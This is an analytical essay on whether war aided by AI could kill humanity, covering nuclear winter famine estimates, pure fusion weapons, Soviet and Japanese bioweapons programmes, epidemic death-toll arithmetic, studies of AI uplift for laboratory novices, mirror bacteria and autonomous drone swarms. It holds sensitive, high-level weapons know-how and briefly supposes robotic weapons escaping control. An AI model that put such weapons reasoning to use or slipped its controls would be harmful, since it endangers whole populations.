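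Fallout is radioactive dust. Fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, leaves radioactive fragments. If a bomb explodes near the ground, these fragments mix with the soil it throws up and come down over the next day or so, mostly downwind. Fallout from an American test in the Pacific in 1954 sickened people on Rongelap, an atoll about 150 kilometres away.

The radiation from fresh fallout weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, the dose rate falls to a tenth for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. Compared with its level after one hour, it is about a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days, and a thousandth after two weeks. People who could stay in a good basement for two weeks would avoid most of the danger. Fallout could kill many millions who had no shelter or ran out of water, but it is unlikely to kill everyone because it fades fast and lands unevenly.

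### How burning cities could cause a famine

Famine could kill many more people than the explosions, including people in countries that took no part in the war. This would require each of the following steps to occur on a large scale.

Nuclear warheads would make a lot of smoke only if they hit places with a lot to burn. An attack on missile silos in open country would make relatively little. But ports, airfields, headquarters and arms factories are often in or near cities, so even an attack on military targets could start large urban fires.

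Heat from a nuclear explosion starts many small fires, and broken gas pipes start more. These fires may merge. In a firestorm, the rising hot air draws in strong winds from all sides, which feed a single huge fire. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki, with its hills and different layout, did not.

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But a hot enough fire can push soot above the rain, into the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Sunlight then warms the black particles and lifts them higher, so they can remain there for years.

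The soot cools the Earth by absorbing sunlight before it reaches the ground. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) calculated that 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the Earth's surface by 7 to 8 °C on average. The paper puts the cooling at the depth of the last ice age at about 5 °C.

Crops would get less light, warmth and rain, and frosts would shorten the growing season. Even a few frosty nights in summer can ruin a harvest.

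**Starvation.** People would live on stored food for a few months, and governments would probably ban food exports. After that, the number of survivors would depend on how much food was still being grown and who received it.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues used a climate model to simulate the effects of six amounts of soot from nuclear war. Five represented wars between India and Pakistan, and the sixth a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. They used the results to estimate how much food farms and fisheries would produce, and then how many people each country could feed.

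| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths (millions) | Deaths from hunger by the end of the second year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

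In the largest war, crops would yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years later, and hunger would kill about fifteen times as many people as the weapons. Even in the smallest war, hunger would kill more than nine times as many people as the weapons.

The two largest scenarios require more weapons than the countries could readily use. In one, India and Pakistan use 500 warheads, but they have about 360 between them. In the other, Russia and the United States hit cities with 4,400 warheads, which is more than all nine nuclear powers have deployed. Russia and the United States could reach that number by loading more warheads from storage, but they would have to aim most of their warheads at cities and lose few to enemy attacks.

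Two assumptions in the famine estimates also raise the estimated death toll: that countries stop trading food and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. But in the crop model, farmers still have fuel, fertiliser and seed, which a world war could cut off. Xia and colleagues also assume that each country shares its food to keep as many people alive as possible, which may be optimistic.

### The dispute over soot

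The most uncertain part of the chain is how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The amount can be written as a product:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × material burned per square metre × share that turns into soot × share that reaches the stratosphere

Suppose that 1,000 square kilometres burn and 2% of the burned material turns into soot. In a dense city where 100 kilograms burn per square metre and 80% of the soot reaches the stratosphere, 1.6 million tonnes of soot end up there. In a spread-out city where 20 kilograms burn per square metre and only 5% of the soot gets that high, the total is 20,000 tonnes, one-eightieth as much. These numbers are invented, but they show how two careful teams could reach very different answers.

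In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the smallest war in the table. They modelled the fires rather than assuming how high the soot would rise. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, compared with the 5 million tonnes that Robock's group had assumed. The simulated effect on the climate was slight.

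Robock and colleagues objected that the simulated fires were too weak. Reisner's team had based its city on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less fuel per square metre than the crowded centre of an Indian or Pakistani city. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, while a firestorm can burn for hours. Reisner and colleagues replied with further simulations and stood by their conclusion.

In 2020 a team at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, tried a range of assumptions about how much fuel there was to burn. With little fuel, the smoke stayed low and rain soon removed it. With a lot of fuel, enough soot reached the stratosphere to cool the world for several years. This suggests that the two groups disagree mostly about what cities contain and how they burn, and only a little about the climate.

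Real fires offer some evidence for each side. In 1991, some scientists predicted that burning oil wells in Kuwait would disrupt the climate across Asia, but the smoke stayed too low. In 2017, forest fires in western Canada put about 300,000 tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, and sunlight then lifted it about ten kilometres higher, as the theory predicts. Nobody has measured the smoke from a burning modern city, where plastics would make a lot of soot but concrete and steel wouldn't burn.

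At the request of Congress, the US National Academies reviewed the question in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee accepted that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the surface and damage farming. But it found serious gaps in knowledge at every step, including how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and it did not endorse any single estimate of deaths. It recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. A United Nations panel of scientists is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

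If the 25-fold difference between the two estimates also applied to a war between Russia and the United States, that war would put 6 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere instead of the 150 million that Xia and colleagues assumed. That is close to their smallest scenario, in which about a quarter of a billion people starve. The comparison is crude because larger weapons start larger fires, which may lift smoke more effectively. But it suggests that famine after such a war could kill anywhere from a few hundred million people to more than five billion. Even the highest figure leaves survivors, and researchers at the RAND Corporation found it hard to see how a nuclear war could kill everyone.

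### Why hydrogen bombs need uranium or plutonium

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, gets much of its energy from fusion, in which light atoms join together. Fusion requires extreme heat and pressure, which only a fission explosion has ever produced on the scale needed for a weapon. Every hydrogen bomb therefore contains a smaller fission bomb to set it off, and every fission bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

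The system for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons depends on the material for a bomb being hard to make. A country that knows how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium suitable for weapons, and neither occurs in nature in usable form. The country has to enrich uranium in a special plant, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. Such plants are expensive and hard to hide, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can concentrate on them and on the material they produce.

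### What a pure fusion weapon would change

A pure fusion weapon would not need a fission explosion, so it would not need uranium or plutonium. Martin suggests that factories could make such weapons like any others. This would undermine most nuclear arms control, because inspectors would no longer have an obvious material to track. Many more countries could build nuclear weapons, possibly without anyone noticing.

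Martin's claim is slightly overstated, because the fusion fuel that ignites most easily contains tritium, a scarce, radioactive form of hydrogen that comes mainly from fission reactors. Half of any supply decays in about twelve years, so an arsenal would need its tritium replaced regularly. Governments restrict tritium exports, but the agency's inspectors don't track it the way they track plutonium. If pure fusion weapons became possible, governments could build a new inspection system around tritium, though it would probably be weaker than the present one.

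Such a weapon would also produce much less fallout, because fallout comes mainly from fission. Its neutrons would still make some nearby material radioactive, mostly for a short time. Less fallout would spare people downwind, but it could also make leaders more willing to use the weapon. It would not prevent a famine caused by smoke from burning cities, because it would set cities on fire just as other nuclear weapons do.

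Pure fusion weapons would affect the size of arsenals differently in different countries. Russia and the United States have large stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium left over from the Cold War, so a shortage of material isn't what limits their arsenals. China has much smaller stocks, and many other countries have none. Pure fusion weapons would therefore do more to create new nuclear powers than to enlarge the biggest arsenals, at least at first. With more nuclear powers, more wars could turn nuclear, and there would be more chances for one of them to draw in the great powers.

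### The present state of fusion research

As far as is publicly known, no pure fusion weapon exists. The US Department of Energy disclosed after the Cold War that it had invested substantially in developing one and that no credible design had resulted. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work on the first atomic bomb, urged President Clinton in a 1997 letter not to fund research on new kinds of nuclear weapon, including pure fusion weapons. He argued that any new type would eventually spread to other countries and threaten the United States.

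Suzanne Jones and Frank von Hippel discussed a related problem in *The Question of Pure Fusion Explosions Under the CTBT* (1998). The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions but doesn't define the term. Laboratories were planning experiments that would release small bursts of fusion energy, and it was unclear whether the treaty permitted them. Jones and von Hippel worried that some of this research might eventually help someone develop a pure fusion weapon. They wanted governments to agree on limits for the most worrying experiments before anyone knew whether such a weapon was possible. Waiting for proof would have been riskier, because a country that could prove it was possible would already have most of what it needed to build one.

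In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to achieve ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target holding the fuel. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules, and the reaction released about 3.15. In April 2025 the facility produced 8.6 megajoules, about as much energy as two kilograms of TNT, while the Hiroshima bomb released roughly seven million times as much.

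The equipment is a bigger obstacle than the energy. The lasers fill a building the size of a sports stadium, and a weapon would have to work without equipment that large. In the 2022 experiment, the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, nearly a hundred times what the fusion released. Ignition therefore shows that a small amount of fuel can burn without a fission explosion, which was not certain before, but not that a weapon is possible.

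AI might speed up this research by improving simulations and choosing better experiments. But it would still need to check the simulations against experiments, and the facility can fire its lasers only a few hundred times a year. Nobody has shown publicly that a pure fusion weapon of any useful size is physically possible, and if it isn't, more research will not produce one, with or without AI.

### Very large bombs

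Hydrogen bombs have no obvious upper limit on their yield. Alex Wellerstein's *The untold story of the world's biggest nuclear bomb* (2021) describes how Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, told an advisory committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission in July 1954 that his laboratory at Livermore was considering two designs, Gnomon, with a yield of 1,000 megatons, and Sundial, with a yield of 10,000 megatons. If the warheads in today's military stockpiles averaged 200 kilotons each, which is only a rough guess, they would total about 2,000 megatons, a fifth of Sundial's yield.

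The committee was not impressed, and the laboratory never built either bomb. The Soviet Union came closest in October 1961, when it tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, later known as the Tsar Bomba, over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The designers had planned for 100 megatons but halved the yield to reduce the fallout. The bomb was so heavy that a specially modified aircraft had to carry it slowly to the target, and it never became a regular weapon.

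Very large bombs also waste most of their energy. The distance at which the blast destroys buildings grows only with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb a thousand times as powerful has ten times the reach and destroys a hundred times the area. A thousand of the smaller bombs, each on a separate target, would destroy ten times as much area as the large one. More accurate missiles also reduced the need for high yields to make up for a miss. The total yield of the American arsenal peaked in 1960 at about 20,000 megatons and had fallen by nearly 90% by the mid-1990s.

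This history suggests that states want to destroy particular targets rather than maximize yield for its own sake, and smaller warheads do this better. AI would strengthen the preference for smaller warheads if it made weapons more accurate. A very large bomb could still appeal to a government that wanted to frighten its enemies, as Khrushchev did with the Tsar Bomba, or to one that feared a first strike would destroy its other weapons. Kahn's doomsday machine was the extreme version of that idea, and the same objections apply.

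### Whether AI could multiply the arsenals

AI could lead to much larger arsenals by making states want more weapons or by making weapons cheaper to build. The first effect could begin sooner. Suppose a country thinks it needs to have 100 warheads left after an enemy's first strike. If the enemy could destroy 90% of its arsenal, it would need 1,000, but if AI helped the enemy find and destroy 99%, it would need 10,000. Better missile defences would have the same effect, because a country that expected most of its warheads to be intercepted would want to launch more. The country could also hide its weapons better, which would probably be cheaper than building more.

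Governments have multiplied their nuclear arsenals without AI. The United States went from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, with a much smaller economy than it has now. Today's arsenals are well below the Cold War peak mainly because governments decided they had enough. Anyone who claims that AI could multiply them therefore has to explain why governments would change their minds, as well as how they could build the weapons faster.

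If they did change their minds, the old production lines would be gone. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made more than a thousand plutonium cores in a typical year until 1989, when production stopped after federal agents raided the plant over environmental violations. Congress has since required the government to be able to make 80 a year by 2030, and officials have said they will miss that date. At 80 a year, building enough new cores to double the American stockpile would take 46 years. The government could go faster by reusing the thousands of old cores it has in storage and, in an emergency, by relaxing its safety rules.

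Missiles and submarines are also slow to build. Kristensen and Korda report that the American Sentinel missile is at least four years late and will cost about 81% more than planned, and that the first of a new class of American missile submarines is about 17 months late. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test flights have failed. Kristensen and Korda blame Sentinel's problems on poor work by contractors and unrealistic planning, and some of Russia's on sanctions and competing demands from the war in Ukraine. AI might improve the planning and catch design faults before a test. It could do less to speed up digging silos, training welders or building shipyards until robots are capable of that work.

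Martin places advanced nuclear weapons among the long-term dangers, 10 to 30 years away. He thinks AI could not easily automate the research, because it involves complex physical processes, although better simulations might help and could perhaps reproduce some secret work. He expects production to be just as hard to automate, because the work is hazardous and would more or less require humanoid robots. But he thinks that no defence would stop the weapons without enormous advances, and that cheap pure fusion weapons or very accurate missiles could upset deterrence. In his view, whether a war with these weapons would be worse than an ordinary nuclear war depends on whether total explosive power grows or states merely add more small weapons.

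This assessment seems reasonable for pure fusion weapons, but it may understate the danger from ordinary nuclear weapons. A government can build more of the warheads it already knows how to make without a scientific breakthrough. If robots could build factories and other robots, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the main constraints would be plutonium and political will. Martin himself says faster progress in robotics would bring the danger sooner.

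A tenfold increase in the world's usable warheads would bring the number to about 97,000, roughly 40% above the Cold War peak. The death toll of a nuclear war would probably rise by much less than tenfold. The United Nations counted 548 cities with at least a million people in 2018, so the warheads now deployed could already hit each of them seven times. Once a city has burned, a second bomb adds little soot and kills few more people. States could use the extra weapons mainly to attack smaller towns and countries outside the war, but would have little reason to, apart from spite or a doomsday threat.

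## Engineered pathogens

People who worry about extinction through war often pay special attention to engineered pathogens, meaning viruses or bacteria altered to be more harmful, because a contagious disease spreads by itself. A disease released in a single city could in principle reach every country, whereas a country has to use more nuclear weapons to kill more people with them. Martin also puts bioweapons among the first weapons that AI could improve. But governments have seldom used biological weapons, and most of those that developed them later gave them up.

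### Japan's attacks on China

Japan used biological weapons more widely than any other country in modern times. The programme began in 1932 with Shiro Ishii, an army doctor. He had read that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of such weapons, and he reasoned that nobody would have banned them unless they worked (Grunden and Tuovinen, *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). Ishii's organisation, Unit 731, grew to about 3,000 staff at a complex near Harbin, in occupied northeast China. They are thought to have killed about 3,000 prisoners there.

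Japanese aircraft spread disease over the Chinese cities of Ningbo and Changde, and soldiers contaminated wells and ponds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Japan* estimates that tens of thousands of Chinese people died, perhaps as many as 200,000. The range is wide because Japan destroyed most of the records when it surrendered, and because the war also caused epidemics unrelated to these attacks.

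The weapons also harmed the army that used them. Tsuneishi's *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* documents attacks in Zhejiang province that caused more than 10,000 casualties among Japanese troops, including 1,700 deaths. The attacks killed a great many civilians but did not win the war. Afterward, the United States gave Ishii and other members of the unit immunity from prosecution in exchange for their data.

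### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Five military laboratories and nearly 50 institutes with civilian covers took part, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The largest civilian cover was Biopreparat, supposedly a drug manufacturer, which employed more than 30,000 people at its height. Grunden and Tuovinen report that as many as 60,000 people may have worked on the whole programme.

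In April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 68 people died. The Soviet government claimed that the victims had swallowed the bacteria and refused to let Western observers investigate. In 1992, a team of American and Russian scientists established that the victims had breathed in the spores, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

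The Soviet Union ran the programme partly because its officials did not believe the United States had stopped its own. President Nixon had ended American work on offensive biological weapons in November 1969, and reporters had watched the stocks being destroyed. But the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued in secret, as Zilinskas explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). American intelligence had added to Soviet suspicion in the late 1960s by spreading false hints of a hidden programme. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet effort, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reviews. Soviet biologists also had reasons to exaggerate the threat, since they wanted money for modern genetics and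 could get it from the armed forces.

Nobody outside the Russian government knows what the weapons were for. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had never seen the war plans, but they had heard colleagues in the military talk. Some guessed that after a full nuclear exchange, the Soviet Union would have spread contagious diseases among the surviving Americans. Many thought China was the main target. Zilinskas argues that the Soviet Union would have wanted a non-contagious disease for use against China, because a contagious one could have spread back across the land border.

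The first guess describes the kind of war most likely to endanger humanity, because the disease would strike people who had already lost their hospitals and much of their food. However, the Soviet Union never completed or tested the device that would have carried biological agents on its largest intercontinental missile. Russia promised in 1992 to let American and British inspectors into its military laboratories but broke that promise, and it now denies that an offensive programme ever existed.

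### A treaty without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol allowed states to develop and stockpile biological weapons as long as they did not use them first. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned both, and almost every country has now joined. But it has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, against the United States and Ukraine, and the Council rejected its call for an investigation.

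During the treaty negotiations, the Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory. The United States and Britain settled for a treaty without them, partly because they had already given up their own weapons and thought a rival would gain little by keeping some. Inspections would also have been harder than for nuclear missiles, which sit in single-purpose silos and carry warheads that inspectors can count. The equipment that grows bacteria for a weapon can also grow them for a vaccine, and a state could destroy its whole stock of a pathogen except for one small sample and start again later.

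From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a system of declarations and visits to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does have compulsory inspections and an agency to carry them out. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the biological treaty. AI could search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme, but it could not easily show what happens inside a closed military laboratory.

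### Why most states gave these weapons up

Biological weapons have been poor at winning battles. Infected people may feel well for days or weeks, which is too long for a general who wants to capture a port tomorrow. The weather affects where the germs go and how long they live. In British trials at sea after the Second World War, germs in the open air died quickly, and sunlight sometimes cut their half-life from minutes to seconds. The diseases that spread best from person to person are also the hardest to control. In Zhejiang, Japanese soldiers caught diseases that their own army had spread.

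In 1959, Britain announced the end of its offensive biological weapons research, and the United States followed ten years later. Both countries had nuclear weapons, so neither needed germs to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who urged the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons, argued that the United States had nothing to gain from showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

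Grunden and Tuovinen judge the Geneva Protocol "only a qualified success". They suggest that fear of retaliation, technical limits and the awkwardness of the weapons it bans may explain why states have used them so rarely. If they are right, much of the restraint depends on these weapons being hard to use, and advances in biology could make them easier to use.

### What could change a government's mind

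A government might be more willing to release a contagious disease if it had first protected its own people, and AI could help by speeding up vaccine design. But vaccinating a whole country in secret would be very difficult, and even a vaccine that protected 95% of a country of 1.4 billion people would leave 70 million at risk. The pathogen could also mutate as it spread through billions of people, until the vaccine no longer worked. This route would lead to extinction only if the protection failed, because otherwise a large part of the attacker's population would survive.

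A government might also be tempted to weaken a rival with an engineered pathogen if it could pass the outbreak off as natural. Despite years of work, investigators still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. Hiding an attack would be harder during a war, because the victim would immediately suspect its enemy. But it would do so even if the outbreak was natural, and with no time to investigate, it might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

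A weak state might want biological weapons as a cheap deterrent. But it would have to convince its enemies that the weapon works, and it cannot test a contagious disease in the desert the way it could test a bomb. If it revealed enough to be believed, its enemies could start work on a vaccine. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by the Gulf War of 1991. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that commanders had authority to fire them if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad. But Iraq did not admit to having an offensive programme until 1995, so the threat could not have deterred its enemies during the war.

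Great powers have had little need for such a deterrent because they have nuclear weapons. That could change if AI helped a rival find their submarines and mobile missiles. A government that no longer trusted its nuclear forces might turn to pathogens, which are easier to hide because they can be stored in a freezer.

A government that expected total defeat might stop caring whether the disease spread back to its own population. Germany did not use its nerve agents in 1945, which shows that even a desperate regime may not use every weapon it has. A leader who did want to release a pathogen would need one that was already made into a weapon, and staff willing to release it.

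### How many people an epidemic could kill

Epidemiologists use R for the number of people whom each infected person would infect, on average, if nobody was immune. Suppose that everyone in the world is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a population of N people, a given person avoids infection by one particular carrier with probability 1 − R/N. If a share z of the population eventually catches the disease, there are z × N carriers to avoid. The chance of avoiding them all is close to exp(−R·z), and this must equal the share of people who never catch it, 1 − z. Therefore

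z = 1 − exp(−R·z)

The equation has z on both sides, but repeated guesses solve it. With R = 3, a first guess of z = 1 gives 0.950 on the right. Putting 0.950 back in gives 0.942, and further rounds settle at about 0.94. So about 94% of people catch the disease, and the other 6% do not because the epidemic runs out of new people to infect before it reaches them.

If the disease kills 60% of those who catch it, about 4.7 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people die and 3.6 billion survive. About 3.1 billion survivors recover and half a billion never catch it. No known disease that spreads easily through the air kills close to 60% of its victims.

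| Share of infected people who die | Survivors if R = 3 | Survivors if R = 6 | Survivors if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.6 billion | 3.3 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 90% | 1.3 billion | 850 million | 830 million |
| 99% | 570 million | 100 million | 83 million |
| 100% | 490 million | 21 million | 380,000 |

In this calculation, even a disease that spreads very easily and kills everyone who catches it leaves about as many people alive as live in Iceland. Most of the assumptions also make the epidemic worse than a real one would be, such as that nobody stays at home, wears a mask, closes a border or lives on a remote island. In practice, people would take such precautions once they saw neighbours dying, and R would fall.

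Other assumptions could make the estimated death toll too low. The calculation leaves out deaths from hunger or untreated illness after farms and hospitals lose their workers, and it assumes only one disease. If a war released five diseases like the first example, and surviving one did not affect a person's chance of surviving the others, about 130 million people would remain. That figure could be too low, because diseases spread less easily among scattered survivors, or too high, because those survivors would be weaker and have fewer doctors.

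Killing everyone would therefore require a disease that infects everyone and kills everyone it infects. These requirements can conflict, since victims who die quickly have less time to infect others. The RAND researchers who doubted that nuclear war could kill everyone did not rule out extinction by pathogens, though they thought it would be very hard to bring about.

### What AI adds now

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether chatbots help untrained people do laboratory work. Its 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resembled making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading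 language models with some safety filters switched off.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. At growing cells, the easiest of the three, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, people with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so AI may not have helped at all. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any chatbot.

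The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people succeeded. Specialists and forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed. At the lower rates that occurred, a trial of this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, and AI models have improved since the trial.

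Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. AI made little difference on only one test, which asked for long written answers about virology. Together, the two experiments suggest that chatbots can supply knowledge faster than they can teach hands-on skills.

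Anthropic assessed a stronger model in its June 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It concluded that without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it had little commercial reason to invent the first conclusion. As far as is publicly known, nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with models released in 2026.

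Specialised AI can also help trained biologists design viruses. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The experiment showed that AI can design a working virus that does not exist in nature, although these viruses cannot infect people, and the genomes of viruses that can are usually more complicated.

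### Why novices tell us little about states

A government can hire people with twenty years of laboratory experience, buy their equipment legally and let them fail many times, so it does not need a chatbot to explain basic laboratory work. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so the same model may help them more than it helps a student. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* argues that large companies and governments such as the United States and China are the most likely to control AI that can create new weapons. Safeguards that stop a public chatbot from answering dangerous questions would do little to restrain a government with its own model. A state can also get around DNA companies that refuse suspicious orders by making its own DNA.

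For a state, AI's more important effect may be to reduce the number of people a programme needs. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands, and outsiders learned its full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. If AI did most of the research, a government could run a programme with a few hundred people. There would then be fewer people who might defect or refuse to take part, and fewer buildings visible in satellite images.

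AI would not remove the need for experiments. Animals are an imperfect guide to how a disease affects people, and laboratory tests can't show how far it would spread across the world. A government could find that out only by releasing the pathogen. A state that wanted a controllable weapon therefore could not know in advance whether it had one, and even a leader who wanted to kill everyone could not be confident of succeeding.

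### Mirror life

The epidemic equation would not apply to a mirror bacterium, because its victims could catch it from soil, water or plants as well as from one another. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes proteins from left-handed building blocks and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody can make yet, would use the opposite forms throughout.

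In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, calling for nobody to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Some of the scientists, including Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells before they changed their minds. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium or be unable to break it down. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and crops, with no obvious way to remove it.

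Several parts of this argument are uncertain. A mirror bacterium might grow slowly or starve, because much of the food it encountered would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues thought it could find enough food with no handedness, but nobody can test this without getting close to making the organism. They estimated that building one would take at least ten years and a large investment. AI might shorten that time, which is one reason to settle the question early.

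Researchers met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 to discuss which mirror-life research to prohibit. They broadly supported not making mirror cells but agreed less on where the research leading up to them should stop. Single mirror molecules are harmless and could make longer-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but some could also become parts of a mirror cell.

A mirror bacterium would have all the disadvantages that led states to abandon germ weapons. It would also harm the country that released it, and no quarantine could keep it out of the soil. It would make sense only as a version of Kahn's doomsday machine. An accident during research seems at least as likely as deliberate use, and a war could make one more likely by encouraging governments to rush their work and keep it secret.

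### Whether AI helps attack or defence more

The first step in defending against an engineered pathogen is to detect it. Laboratories can read the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, and software can look for sequences that are new and becoming more common. AI should be good at finding these sequences, provided that the samples are collected.

Protective equipment and clean air work even against new diseases. A well-fitting respirator filters out airborne viruses whatever their genes, while better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet lamps reduce the amount of virus in a room. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others (R = 3), any combination of these measures that prevents more than two-thirds of infections brings R below 1, and the outbreak dies out.

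Vaccines take longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that interval to 100 days. If cases doubled every four days, one case would become about 33 million in that time. If respirators and clean air slowed the doubling to every ten days, there would be only about a thousand cases when the vaccine arrived.

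AI may favour attackers because they can choose the disease and the moment, while defenders have to prepare for any disease at any time. An attacker needs only one design that works, but defenders have to design a vaccine, test it, make billions of doses and persuade people to take them, and AI can speed up the design far more than the other steps. 80,000 Hours worries that new weapons could arrive faster than safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends delaying broad access to the AI capabilities that most help attackers while putting more AI to work on defence.

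However, far more people work on curing diseases than on spreading them, and they can use the same AI. Defenders can also filter a pathogen out of the air without understanding it, so the attacker's advantage in design applies mostly against vaccines and drugs. Preventing extinction is easier than protecting a country, because it requires keeping only a small part of humanity alive.

War would weaken these defences. Governments would stop sharing pathogen samples, bombing could cut power to ventilation systems and vaccine factories, and enemies would not believe each other's warnings. Fighting would reduce international travel, which would slow the disease, but armies and refugees would still carry it.

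War would disrupt respirators less than other defenses against engineered pathogens, because people can store them at home for years. Buying one for every American at $30 each would cost about $10 billion, roughly 1% of the country's annual military spending. Israel similarly supplied its citizens with gas masks from 1990, when it feared an Iraqi chemical attack, until 2014.

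## Robotic weapons

Respirators and clean air would not protect people from machines that find and shoot them. Robotic weapons don't multiply as pathogens do, so an attacker would need roughly one machine for each victim. But machines can search for survivors, whereas an epidemic ends when it can no longer reach new people to infect.

### Autonomous weapons and swarms

An autonomous weapon selects a target and attacks it without a person approving the strike. The person who switches it on may not know exactly whom it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone that a pilot steers by video is not autonomous.

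Simple autonomous weapons have existed since at least the Second World War, when some torpedoes steered towards the sound of a ship. A 2017 survey cited by Maas and colleagues found 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator. In 2021 a UN report suggested that a Turkish-made drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya on its own.

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) defines a swarm as a group of drones that exchange information and change their behaviour in response. A large group of drones is not a swarm if people coordinate all the drones' actions or program them in advance.

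Robots could kill in ways that nuclear weapons and pathogens cannot. They could use software to select targets by uniform, age or skin colour, though with many mistakes. Buildings and farmland would stay usable, without fallout. The attacker could recall the robots partway through an attack, or send them to search a ruined city for survivors.

This makes robots attractive to a government that wants its enemy's land, which is one of the two motives for killing civilians that Downes found. But it makes extinction by accident less likely, because a drone normally goes only where someone sends it, whereas a pathogen keeps spreading after its makers want it to stop. For robots to kill everyone, somebody would have to send them against every country, including their own, or the machines would have to malfunction or escape control on a huge scale.

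Robotic weapons may also be hard to recall, because a drone that operates without radio contact to avoid enemy jamming can't receive its owner's order to return.

### The case for calling swarms weapons of mass destruction

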